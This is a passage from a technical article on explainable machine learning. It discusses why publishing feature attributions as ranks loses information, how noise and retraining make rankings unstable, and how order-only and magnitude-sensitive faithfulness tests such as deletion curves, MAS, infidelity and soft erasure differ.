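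Saving space is a poor reason to publish only ranks, because scores stored at lower precision take up about as much space. The simplest way to store ranks from 1 to 196 is one byte each, which takes 1,568 bits. Scores rounded to 256 evenly spaced levels take the same space, plus two numbers for the ends of the range. Rounding would give some patches equal scores, but it would keep the approximate gaps, ratios and signs.

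### Comparing groups of elements

An analyst who wants to avoid numbers can still recover some of what the ranking lost by ranking groups of elements as well as single elements. In S, "superb" scores 0.60, more than the combined 0.13 for "funny" and "truly". In T, "superb" scores 0.40, less than the combined 0.55 for the other two words. Comparing "superb" with the pair therefore distinguishes S from T, even though both rank the single words in the same order.

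Including the empty group, whose total is 0, also restores the signs. "Yet" ranks below the empty group in both S and T, so it lowered the output. "Truly" and "yet" together rank above the empty group in S, where their total is 0.02, and below it in T, where their total is −0.05.

For the three positive words, the ranking leaves open only whether "superb" outweighs "funny" and "truly" combined. The order of the single words settles every other comparison. For example, "superb" and "truly" together must outweigh "funny" and "truly", because "superb" outweighs "funny". The ranking alone allows "superb" anything from a third to all of the three words' combined score. Its share is above one half if it outweighs the other two combined (82% in S), and between a third and one half if it does not (42% in T).

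The number of open comparisons grows quickly with more elements. Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, counted the ways to order all the groups once the order of the single elements is fixed. The count covers orders without ties in which every element has a positive effect:

| Elements | Orders of groups for each ranking | Orders that additive scores can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
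| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 5 | 546 | 516 | 95% |
| 6 | 169,444 | 124,187 | 73% |
| 7 | 560,043,206 | 214,580,603 | 38% |

For five or more elements, the numbers in the third column are smaller than those in the second because some orders look consistent but no set of scores can produce them by addition.

### When additive scores exist

This problem first arose in the theory of probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wanted to base probability on judgements that one event is more likely than another, without assuming any numbers. Under his main axiom, if group B ranks above group A, and neither contains any element of group C, then B and C together must rank above A and C together.

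When sets of words are ranked by the sum of their scores, adding the same new word to two sets never changes their order. A ranking obtained by testing the model directly may not have this property. Suppose that a model's output rises by 0.08 for "funny" alone and 0.05 for "truly" alone, but by 0.63 for "superb" and "funny" together and 0.68 for "superb" and "truly" together. "Funny" outranks "truly" on its own but ranks below it when "superb" is present. No single score per word can reproduce both results, so the reversal is evidence of an interaction between words that no additive explanation can represent.

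De Finetti conjectured that his axiom, together with a few basic requirements such as transitivity, was enough to guarantee that matching probabilities exist. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, recounts how Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved the conjecture in 1959 with an ordering built on five elements. Maclagan gives an example of the same size. Number the elements from 1 to 5 in rising order of importance. The ordering obeys de Finetti's axiom and contains these four comparisons:

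- 1 and 2 together outweigh 4
- 1 and 4 together outweigh 2 and 3
- 2 and 4 together outweigh 1 and 5
- 3 and 5 together outweigh 1, 2 and 4

Across the four winning groups, elements 1, 2 and 4 appear twice each, and 3 and 5 appear once each. The losing groups contain the same elements the same number of times. Adding the four comparisons would therefore make a sum of scores larger than itself, so no set of scores can fit all four. Reversing only the comparison between 4 and the pair 1 and 2, along with the comparisons that follow from it, removes the contradiction. The scores 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22 then fit the whole order.

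Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that this kind of contradiction is the only obstacle to additive numbers. In the version in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011), additive numbers exist if and only if there is no list of comparisons in which every element appears equally often in the winning groups and the losing groups. With four elements or fewer, de Finetti's axiom already rules out every such list.

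An analyst would rarely have a complete order to check, since 196 patches form 2¹⁹⁶ groups. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) covers the partial case for probabilities, where some pairs of events are not compared and the given comparisons mix "more likely" with "at least as likely". For attributions, linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, can either find scores that fit the available comparisons or establish that none exist.

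### Whether the scores are unique

Even a complete order of groups usually leaves the scores undetermined. Chevyrev and colleagues explain that if no two groups tie, the scores that fit the order and have a fixed total fill the interior of a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Ordering the groups splits the cone for one ranking into smaller cones, but each is still full-dimensional, so small enough changes to the scores don't alter the order. For seven elements with positive scores, identifying one of the 214,580,603 smaller cones takes about 28 bits on top of the 12 bits for the ranking itself.

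Not all the comparisons are needed to identify the cone. Chevyrev and colleagues report that, for five elements, between five and eight comparisons determine an additive order of all 32 groups. But the decisive comparisons differ from one order to another, so an analyst without the scores cannot list them in advance.

Exact ties determine the scores more precisely than any number of strict comparisons, because a tie gives an equation and a strict comparison gives only an inequality. Suppes (1986), in *Comment on Peter C. Fishburn, The Axioms of Subjective Probability*, gives the simplest case: if all n elements tie, each must have 1/n of the total. If "funny" tied with "truly", and "superb" tied with the two together, their shares would have to be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) finds that few sets of probabilities are determined in this way when there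 are few elements, but that the number of such sets grows rapidly as elements are added. Scores computed from a neural network will seldom produce exact ties between groups, so ties have little practical use for recovering attributions.

Another way to get unique scores is to compare multiples. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure Strictly Agreeing*, Suppes and Zanotti (1976) let each side of a comparison count the same event more than once, and prove that a consistent order of such sums determines the probabilities uniquely. In S, "superb" outweighs seven copies of "funny" but not eight, so the ratio of their scores is between 7 and 8. Two copies of "superb" tie with 15 of "funny", so the ratio is exactly 7.5. In T, seven copies of "superb" tie with eight of "funny", so the ratio is 8/7.

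Comparing multiples amounts to measuring, with "funny" as the unit. De Finetti's work of the 1930s relied on something similar, an unlimited supply of equally likely events to compare with the ones of interest. For attributions, the analyst can't get these comparisons by repeating the word, because writing "funny" 15 times in a review produces a different text, to which the model may respond differently. The analyst would have to calculate the multiples from the scores.

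## When close scores make the order unreliable

Sorting turns every gap between neighbouring scores, large or small, into one step. In S, the scores ranked 1 and 2 differ by 0.52, while those ranked 2 and 3 differ by only 0.03. If the scores are noisy, an error too small to affect how anyone interprets them can still change the order. Methods that estimate Shapley values from a sample give slightly different scores on every run, and retraining the same kind of model with a new random seed can change the scores much more.

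### The chance of a swap

Suppose the true scores of two elements differ by d, and a method adds random error to both. The measured difference then varies around d with standard deviation s. The elements swap places when the measured difference falls below zero, which is d/s standard deviations below its average. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of a swap is Φ(−d/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The probability is 50% when the true scores are equal, 16% when they differ by s, and 2.3% when they differ by 2s.

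For independent errors, the variances add. If every score in S and T has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, then s is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028:

| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap in S | Chance of a swap in S | Gap in T | Chance of a swap in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, funny | 0.52 | practically 0 | 0.05 | 3.9% |
| funny, truly | 0.03 | 14% | 0.15 | under 0.001% |
| truly, yet | 0.08 | 0.2% | 0.45 | practically 0 |

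The two explanations have the same ranking and the same noise, but they differ in which place is uncertain. In S, "superb" almost never loses first place and the uncertainty is about second, whereas in T first place is the least certain. Two runs disagree more often than you would expect from the table, because the swap can happen in either run. In S, they disagree on the order of "funny" and "truly" 25% of the time.

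Errors in different scores are often correlated, which changes s. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so errors that rise and fall together partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that "funny" and "truly" swap drops from 14% to 7%. Completeness can have the opposite effect, because if the scores must add up to 0.70, any excess on one word must be subtracted from the others. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, this multiplies the variance of a difference by n/(n − 1) for n scores with equal noise and a fixed total. With four words, that raises the chance of a swap from 14% to 18%.

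Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, who wrote that paper, also checked the formula against 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets, retraining the models to see how often each pair changed order. For gaps between 0.5 and 1 standard deviation, the formula predicted a swap rate of 22.7%, and the observed rate was 22.9%. For gaps below 0.5 standard deviations, it overstated the rate, predicting 40% when the observed rate was 18%.

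The formula uses the true gap, but an analyst has only the measured one. Even if "funny" and "truly" had equal true scores, noise of this size would make their measured scores in a single run differ by 0.023 on average. A measured gap of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that the true scores differ.

Averaging M independent runs divides s by √M. To reduce the chance of a swap to 5%, M must be at least 2.71 × s²/d², which means three runs for "funny" and "truly". If the gap were half as large, they would need ten runs.

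### Sampling noise within one model

If only the top-k list is needed, large errors in the scores don't matter unless they move an element across the cut-off. Suppose one estimate of S is 0.05 too high for every word, while another is exact except that "funny" is 0.02 too low and "truly" 0.02 too high. The first estimate produces the correct top two, but the second wrongly lists "superb" and "truly", even though its average error is much smaller.

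Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, base a sampling method on this observation. The mean squared error of estimated Shapley values depends only on how much each element's own marginal gains vary. The chance of a wrong top-k list also depends on the covariance between elements' marginal gains, because it depends on the variance of their differences. The analyst can reduce this chance by choosing a sampling scheme that increases the covariance.

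The CMCS method draws a random set of elements and measures every element's marginal gain against that same set. One at a time, it adds each element outside the set and removes each element inside it. With four words, this takes five runs of the model and yields four gains. If the set contains "superb", both "funny" and "truly" may add less than usual, but the comparison between them is still fair.

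Kolpaczki and colleagues compared CMCS with ApproShapley, an older method that adds elements in random orders. The two methods get almost the same number of marginal gains from a given number of model runs, and their mean squared errors were nearly equal, but CMCS found clearly better top-k lists. The two best methods overall, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by regression) and Stratified SVARM, also swapped first and second place depending on whether the goal was accurate scores or an accurate list. All the test problems had 20 features or fewer, so that exact Shapley values were available for comparison.

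Concentrating on the elements near the cut-off further reduces the number of evaluations needed. A variant called CMCS@K repeatedly samples the pair, one inside the provisional list and one outside, whose confidence intervals overlap most. On a problem built from census data, plain CMCS needed about 138,000 evaluations to guarantee a top-5 list with errors only between elements whose scores differ very little, while CMCS@K needed about 31,000. The guarantee assumes that the estimates are normally distributed.

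In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure how far down a ranking a reader can trust the order. They run the same explanation many times and estimate the distribution of each element's scores. The separability of two elements is 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the area they cover together. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if every pair among its top k elements has a separability of at least a chosen threshold, which they set at 0.9. If the errors are normal and of equal size, a pair at that threshold has about a 3% chance of swapping order.

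At the noise level in the table, S is 2-stable and T only 1-stable, because "superb" and "funny" in T have a separability of 0.88. But k-stability compares the top elements only with each other, so S counts as 2-stable even though "truly" replaces "funny" in second place in 14% of runs. Conti and colleagues also describe a group version, which compares the elements in a top-k list with those outside it. By that test, a longer list can be more reliable than a shorter one. S has reliable top-1 and top-3 lists but no reliable top-2 list. They found a similar pattern in a customer-churn dataset, where the top six features formed a separable group for about 60% of the customers tested, and the top four for only about 30%.

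Those churn results came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on random variations of the input and uses that linear model's coefficients as scores. Conti and colleagues also tested SHAP and DiCE, a method based on counterfactual examples, running each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME on every input in two of the datasets, on 96% in the third and on 74% in the fourth. DiCE was often close to a random baseline. These tests measure repeatability, not accuracy, and Conti and colleagues point out that a method that returned the same arbitrary numbers every time would get a perfect score.

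RAMPART, which repeatedly discards the lower-ranked half of the candidates, trains a new small model on each random sample of the data, so training also adds noise to its scores. Chen and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which ten of 500 features had an effect, with equal steps between their true importances. RAMPART ranked the top ten more accurately than SHAP, permutation importance (the loss of accuracy after shuffling a feature) and the models' own importance scores, and its lead was largest when the steps were large. The researchers also ranked 1,104 genes by their importance for predicting how cancer cells respond to a drug, and found earlier research linking all of the top ten genes to the drug's pathways or to related cancers. This is weaker evidence than the simulation results because the true order of the genes is unknown.

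The proof that RAMPART works assumes that the more important of two features ranks higher more than half the time when both appear in the same sample. The assumption fails if two features carry the same information and neither is more important. Chen and colleagues list highly correlated features as an unsolved problem.

### Noise from retraining

Running the explainer more times cannot remove differences between trained models. Caraker and colleagues measured the noise from the explainer and from training on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. When they explained one neural network 20 times with different background samples, 11% of the pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Across 20 networks trained from different random starting points, 87% did. Using more background data reduced the 11% to 4%, but it would not reduce the differences between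 networks.

Their main theorem is about collinear features, which are so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. It considers three properties that people might want from a feature ranking:

- **Faithful:** if a feature scores higher than another in a given model, it also ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model of the class, such as every model that a training procedure might produce.
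- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

Under the theorem, no ranking can have all three properties if, for every pair of features in a collinear group, one feature scores higher in some model and the other scores higher in another model. The authors call this assumption the Rashomon property.

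The proof takes two such features, A and B. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say A. A stable ranking then puts A above B for every model. But by assumption, B scores higher in some model. A ranking faithful to that model must put B above A, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a computer proof checker.

These steps don't use correlation, so how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often its assumption holds. The argument for the assumption starts with two features, A and B, that can be swapped without changing the distribution of the data. If a model relies more on A than on B, swapping its two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on B. If the training procedure favours neither feature, each order appears half the time.

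Real features are rarely interchangeable, and their order is unstable only when they are close in importance as well as correlated, as the swap formula would suggest. In the breast-cancer data, which describe cell nuclei, a perimeter measure and an area measure with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but very different importance, and changed order in only 2%. A set of real loan records had three correlated pairs, none of which were unstable.

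To measure how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, the less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more. A single unstable pair is enough to count a dataset with hundreds of pairs as unstable, so the survey does not show that most rankings are mostly wrong.

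The authors call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is close to 10%. But pairs with lower rates can also cross the threshold by chance. The authors calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of doing so, and a dataset with many such pairs has many chances to be counted wrongly. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

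### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which gives up completeness. It trains several models (typically 25), averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the average gap between two features is small compared with its noise. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of order changes within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Repeating the SHAP calculation on resampled data for a single model left the rate at 18.8%.

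Some pairs need many more models. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the order still changed 30% of the time when scores were averaged over 25 models. It stopped changing with averages of 50, but the authors had trained only 50 models, so they had just one such average. By their formula, about 120 models are needed. A reported tie may therefore mean that the features are equally important, or only that the analyst trained too few models to tell them apart.

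Besides requiring more training, averaging doesn't explain any particular model. In a simulated lending system, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for the rejection depending on which of 25 similar models assessed them. The average shows which features such models generally rely on, and it stays the same whichever model the lender uses. But an applicant might reasonably want to know why a particular model rejected them, and that model may have relied heavily on one of the tied features. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend also reporting its own scores, with a warning that the order may change after retraining.

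### Agreement over the whole list and at the top

Researchers often summarize the stability of a ranking with Spearman's rank correlation. For two rankings of n elements without ties, it is 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared changes in rank. Another common measure is top-k overlap, often calculated as the number of elements in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one of them (the Jaccard similarity). Two top-5 lists that share three elements together contain seven different elements, so their overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43.

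Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, show how far these measures can diverge. They trained six models to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface transport, using 47 input features and almost 6,000 shipments. They averaged each model's SHAP importance over 20 retrainings and compared the resulting rankings. The correlations over all 47 features were high, between 0.83 and 0.98, but the mean top-5 overlap was only 0.44. For one pair of models it was 0.11, meaning that their top-5 lists shared a single feature.

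The correlations were high because most of the features barely mattered in any of the models. With 47 features, two rankings can have a correlation of 0.986 even when their top-5 lists share no features. This happens if the features ranked 1 to 5 swap places with those ranked 6 to 10, each group keeping its internal order, while the other 37 stay where they are. But if the top five stay fixed and the other 42 are in random order, the expected correlation is only 0.29.

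The choice of measure also affected which models looked stable under retraining. Logistic regression had the highest correlation between retrained versions, at 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the two tree-based models. But the tree-based models were the most stable of the six by top-5 overlap, at 0.76 and 0.80. Balfaqih and Arief attribute the tree-based models' lower correlations to the many features with importance near zero, whose order is mostly noise. The study covers only one dataset. The models also differed in accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points, so some of the disagreement between them may reflect real differences in quality.

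Top-k overlap ignores order within the list and treats a swap between near-equal elements at the cut-off like any other error. Chen and colleagues used rank-biased overlap, which calculates the fraction that two rankings share in their top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, giving less weight to each longer list. It does not depend on a single cut-off, but like the other two measures it uses only ranks, so none of the three can distinguish a swap across a score gap of 0.001 from one across a gap of 0.5.

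### Finding and merging unsettled pairs

An analyst who has the scores can check each pair directly:

1. Repeat the explanation with different random seeds and keep every score. If the ranking is supposed to describe more than one trained model, retrain the model as well.
2. For each pair of elements, calculate the difference between their scores in every run, then the mean and standard deviation of those differences. This takes any covariance into account.
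3. If the published scores are averages over M runs, divide the standard deviation by √M.
4. Divide the mean difference by the result. If the ratio is below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 1.96, treat the order of the pair as unsettled and merge the two elements into a tie.

The explainer should be rerun with new seeds before anyone tries to explain why a ranking changed. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced exact ages in census data with the midpoints of age ranges and checked whether the explanations of an income model changed. For LIME, rerunning the explainer with a new seed disturbed the ranking more than changing the ages did. Without the reruns, Patel could easily have blamed the age ranges for what was mostly noise.

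A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of the noise. With normal errors, a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third, and one from 20 runs by about a sixth. But adding runs until a gap looks significant produces too many false findings, because each check is another chance for noise to look like a real gap. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, offer a sequential test that allows for repeated checks.

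The same paper also has a test for scores that have already been computed. It checks whether the first element's true score is higher than those of all the elements below it, then does the same for the second, and stops at the first failure. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the whole order down to that point is correct. The test assumes independent, normally distributed errors. KernelSHAP's errors are not fully independent, but in the paper's experiments the error rate still stayed within the chosen limit.

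A threshold of 1.96, applied to single runs with the noise in the first table, ties "funny" with "truly" in S and "superb" with "funny" in T. The two explanations had identical rankings before the ties and now have different ones, so the ties restore a little of the information about magnitude that sorting removed. The ties also depend on the amount of data, since averaging ten runs would break both.

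Merging unsettled pairs into ties can hide a settled difference when the pairs form a chain. Suppose three elements score 0.10, 0.07 and 0.04, with the same noise. Neither neighbouring pair is settled, but the first element outranks the third, with a ratio of 2.1. Instead of tying all three, the analyst can give each element the range of ranks that the settled comparisons allow, which is 1–2 for the first, 1–3 for the second and 2–3 for the third.

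## Testing the order and testing the magnitudes

An explanation can give the same order on every run and still be wrong about the model. To check whether it is right, researchers change the input and compare the model's response with what the explanation implies. The most common of these tests check only the order, while fewer also check the magnitudes.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes elements one at a time, most important first, and records the model's output after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the elements in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. The usual summary of each test is the area under the curve of the model's output, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

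Suppose that the words in "truly superb yet funny" act independently and that S gives their true effects. S and T have the same signed order, so both explanations produce these curves:

| Step | Word | Output after deleting it | Output after inserting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | superb | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | funny | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 3 | truly | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| 4 | yet | 0.20 | 0.90 |

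If the horizontal axis is the fraction of words processed, the areas are 0.31 for deletion and 0.79 for insertion. Many researchers report the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.48 here. Processing the words in reverse order would give −0.48.

In this table the two outputs in each row add up to 1.10, so the insertion curve gives no information beyond the deletion curve. This is true only because the words act independently. In general the two tests use different inputs. Restoring "superb" alone leaves the same text as deleting the other three words, and *READ* (2026), a study of video models, notes that insertion is therefore equivalent to deletion from the bottom of the ranking up.

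Researchers who work with text often use two related measures. If f(x) is the output for the full input and R is a list of important elements, then:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's prediction depended heavily on the listed elements. Low sufficiency means those elements are nearly enough by themselves to produce it, so lower is better, despite the name. To avoid choosing one list length, Zhou and Shah average both measures over every length from 0 to n. For the curves above, comprehensiveness is (0 + 0.60 + 0.68 + 0.73 + 0.70)/5, or 0.54, and sufficiency is (0.70 + 0.10 + 0.02 − 0.03 + 0)/5, or 0.16.

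Insertion and deletion curves date from 2018 and are still standard. *Learn to Rank* (2026) and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) both measure faithfulness by the difference between the areas under the two curves.

### What a good result supports

Zhou and Shah call order-only tests value-agnostic, because only the ranks affect the result. They prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have this property, and the argument also covers insertion and deletion. These tests use the scores only to set the order of removal, which determines the inputs the model receives. The rest of the calculation uses only the model's outputs on those inputs.

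A good result is therefore evidence for the ranking but not for the magnitudes. Zhou and Shah scored several methods on a sentiment classifier by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness. LIME scored 0.649, SHAP 0.578, Integrated Gradients 0.481, occlusion 0.469, plain gradients 0.218 and a random order 0.006. Searching directly for a high-scoring order gave 0.720. LIME's word order did better than SHAP's on this test, but that isn't evidence that LIME's coefficients are better estimates of how much each word matters.

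An order-only test can even give a better result to an explanation with much less accurate scores. Suppose a third explanation gives "superb" 0.60, "truly" 0.07, "funny" 0.06 and "yet" −0.03. None of its scores is off by more than 0.02, but it puts "truly" and "funny" in the wrong order, so its deletion area is 0.318. T's score for "funny" is off by 0.27, but T has the right order, so it does better on the deletion test, with an area of 0.310.

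VTRACE, the method introduced in *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scores the image patches and words that a vision-language model used for its response. Its last step multiplies all the image scores by one positive number to make them comparable with the word scores. Leaving out this step made no difference when the researchers tested image patches alone, with an insertion area of 0.631 and a deletion area of 0.327 either way. When they ranked patches and words together, the step raised the insertion area from 0.602 to 0.610 and lowered the deletion area from 0.200 to 0.187, because the magnitudes of the image scores then determined how the two lists merged.

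Even the evidence about the order depends on how the test removes elements. Blacking out pixels, blurring them and filling them with noise all give the model different inputs, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice strongly affects which attribution method performs best. The model may also respond to the damage itself, since its training data probably contained no photographs with blacked-out patches. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy called ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random removal. ROAR takes a lot of computation, also uses only the order, and tests a new model instead of the one the explanation was for.

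### Comparing shares of the score with the model's response

The deletion curve contains more information than its area. In the example, the output fell by 0.60, 0.08 and 0.05 and then rose by 0.03. These changes match the scores in S exactly. A test can compare each change with its score instead of using only the area.

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, do this with a test called Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). Their principle is that an element's score should be proportional to the change it causes in the output. MAS sorts the elements by absolute score and runs an ordinary insertion or deletion test. For insertion, it calculates three numbers at each step k:

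- **Model response, MRₖ:** the output after k insertions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and adjusted so that it never falls.
- **Density response, DRₖ:** the absolute scores of the first k elements, divided by the sum of all the absolute scores.
- **Alignment penalty, APₖ:** the distance between the two, |MRₖ − DRₖ|.

The insertion score is the average of MR minus the average of AP, and higher is better. For deletion, the density response is the share of the score that remains. The deletion score is the average of MR plus the average of AP, and lower is better.

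This example leaves out "yet" because sorting by absolute value moves it up the list in T but not in S. As the remaining three words are inserted one at a time, the output of the model behind S rises from 0.20 to 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93. Rescaled, the response is 0, 0.82, 0.93 and 1. The cumulative shares in S match these values, so S has no penalty and scores 0.75. The cumulative shares in T are 0, 0.42, 0.79 and 1. They fall short of the response by 0.40 after the first word and 0.14 after the second, an average penalty of 0.18 over the three insertions, which lowers T's score to 0.57.

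Walker and colleagues also prove that adding a positive constant to every score leaves the older tests unchanged, because the pixels keep their order and the model receives the same inputs at every step. The proof applies only to non-negative scores. If a test sorts by absolute value, adding 0.30 to the scores in T moves "yet" from third place to last. In MAS, the constant makes the shares more equal, which normally changes the penalty.

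They tested this on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, adding between 5% and 50% of the highest score to every pixel's score. The order-only results did not change, while the MAS results changed substantially in every setting.

The main illustration is a photograph of a warplane. On order alone, a variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.992 and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, scored 0.975. The Integrated Gradients map had faint noise across the whole image, so its penalty was 0.183, compared with 0.067 for guided backpropagation. Subtracting the penalties reversed the ranking, with guided backpropagation at 0.908 and the Integrated Gradients variant at 0.809.

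Walker and colleagues regard this as the correct result because the guided backpropagation map is sharper, but sharpness is weak evidence of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey also report that guided backpropagation, the winner here, failed a well-known check because its maps barely changed when researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers. An order-only score of 0.992 also means that the model's response was close to its maximum after the first few steps. The penalty then mostly measures how concentrated a map is, and a concentrated map can score well even if its magnitudes have little to do with the model.

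In 11 of 12 comparisons, MAS also ranked the same three attribution methods more consistently across 5,000 images than the older tests did. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the rankings are correct, because a test that always favoured sharp maps would also be consistent.

MAS is still in use, usually alongside a test that measures only order. Yuan and colleagues put the ordinary insertion and deletion results in their main table and the MAS results in an appendix. VTRACE did best on both, but some of the other methods ranked differently under the two kinds of test. On image patches from one benchmark, AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, beat FlashTrace, which traces influence through a model's written reasoning, on ordinary insertion (0.563 against 0.555) and deletion (0.384 against 0.394). Under MAS, FlashTrace won on both insertion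 (0.410 against 0.392) and deletion (0.528 against 0.547). The gaps are small, but they suggest that AttnLRP ordered the patches better, while FlashTrace gave them scores in better proportion.

### Checking the scale

MAS uses only shares, so multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the result. Dividing S by 100 would leave its MAS result at 0.75, although the scores would then imply that deleting "superb" lowers the output by 0.006 instead of 0.60.

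A completeness check catches this error, but methods that guarantee completeness pass automatically, and scores can add up to the correct total even when the individual scores are wrong. For the full four-word phrase, S and T both pass, although T badly misrepresents the model behind S.

Infidelity checks individual scores as well as their sum. It treats an explanation as a set of predictions about what happens when the input changes. When the changes are removals, it is the average of

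(sum of the removed elements' scores − actual fall in the output)²

over a chosen distribution of removals. Lower is better. For continuous inputs such as pixel brightness, the prediction multiplies each score by the size of the change, so the scores have to be rates, like gradients.

Another test, faithfulness correlation, removes random groups of a fixed number of input features and calculates Pearson's correlation between the fall in output and the sum of the removed features' scores. Adding a constant to every score adds the same amount to every sum, and multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies every sum by that constant, so neither changes the correlation.

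The next table shows the test results for four explanations of the three-word phrase, still assuming that S is correct. Infidelity and the correlation are both computed by removing one word at a time.

| Explanation | Insertion | Correlation | MAS insertion | Infidelity | Sum minus true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.045 | 0.22 |
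| S with 0.30 added to each score | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| S divided by 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.121 | −0.72 |

These tests correspond to the types of scale in measurement theory. Insertion checks the scores as an ordinal scale, faithfulness correlation as an interval scale, and MAS as a ratio scale. Infidelity also checks their absolute size, in units of the model's output. An explanation used to divide up an insurance premium needs to pass the infidelity test, but one used only to show that "superb" mattered 7.5 times as much as "funny" doesn't.

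### Soft erasure

Another way to use the magnitudes is to remove each element in proportion to its score. Zhao and Aletras (2023) call this soft erasure in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. Their test randomly sets some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. If a token scores 0.8, the sufficiency version keeps each number with probability 0.8, and the comprehensiveness version keeps each with probability 0.2. Two explanations that list the same words but score them differently will usually get different results.

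Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and ordinary versions by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure scores a real method's explanation above a random one for the same input. Across five attribution methods and four text datasets, soft erasure raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Even so, the scores are poor. Choosing between the two explanations at random, with no ties, would give 0.5, and only soft comprehensiveness scored higher, by a small margin. Either the measures are unreliable or the methods' explanations were often no better than random ones, and these figures don't show which.

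*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) raises a more serious objection, based on a later version of soft erasure that keeps or removes whole tokens. Each token is kept with a probability equal to its score, so the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores. A method that gives generally high scores therefore keeps more of the text, which helps it in the sufficiency test even if it scores the wrong words highly.

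On a set of film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62, and DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients each kept about 20. Grad-ELLM had the best soft sufficiency, 0.138 (higher is better in this version). Random scores came second with 0.132, and the best of the established methods in the comparison got 0.089.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. All explanations then keep the same expected number of words. For example, the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 average 0.6. If π is 0.42, α is 2 and the scores become 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarizes the results as an area.

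With the correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on both language models tested. For comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan also found that the real methods outperformed random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. They could not say whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest.

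The correction also removes some information about magnitude. An explanation that started with the scores 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 would get the same result as one that started with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, because the first scores are the squares of the second. Yet the top word has 64% of the total in the first explanation and 50% in the second. The corrected test is still magnitude-sensitive, since most changes to the scores affect it, but it cannot detect differences in proportions that come from raising every score to the same power.

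### When the tests disagree

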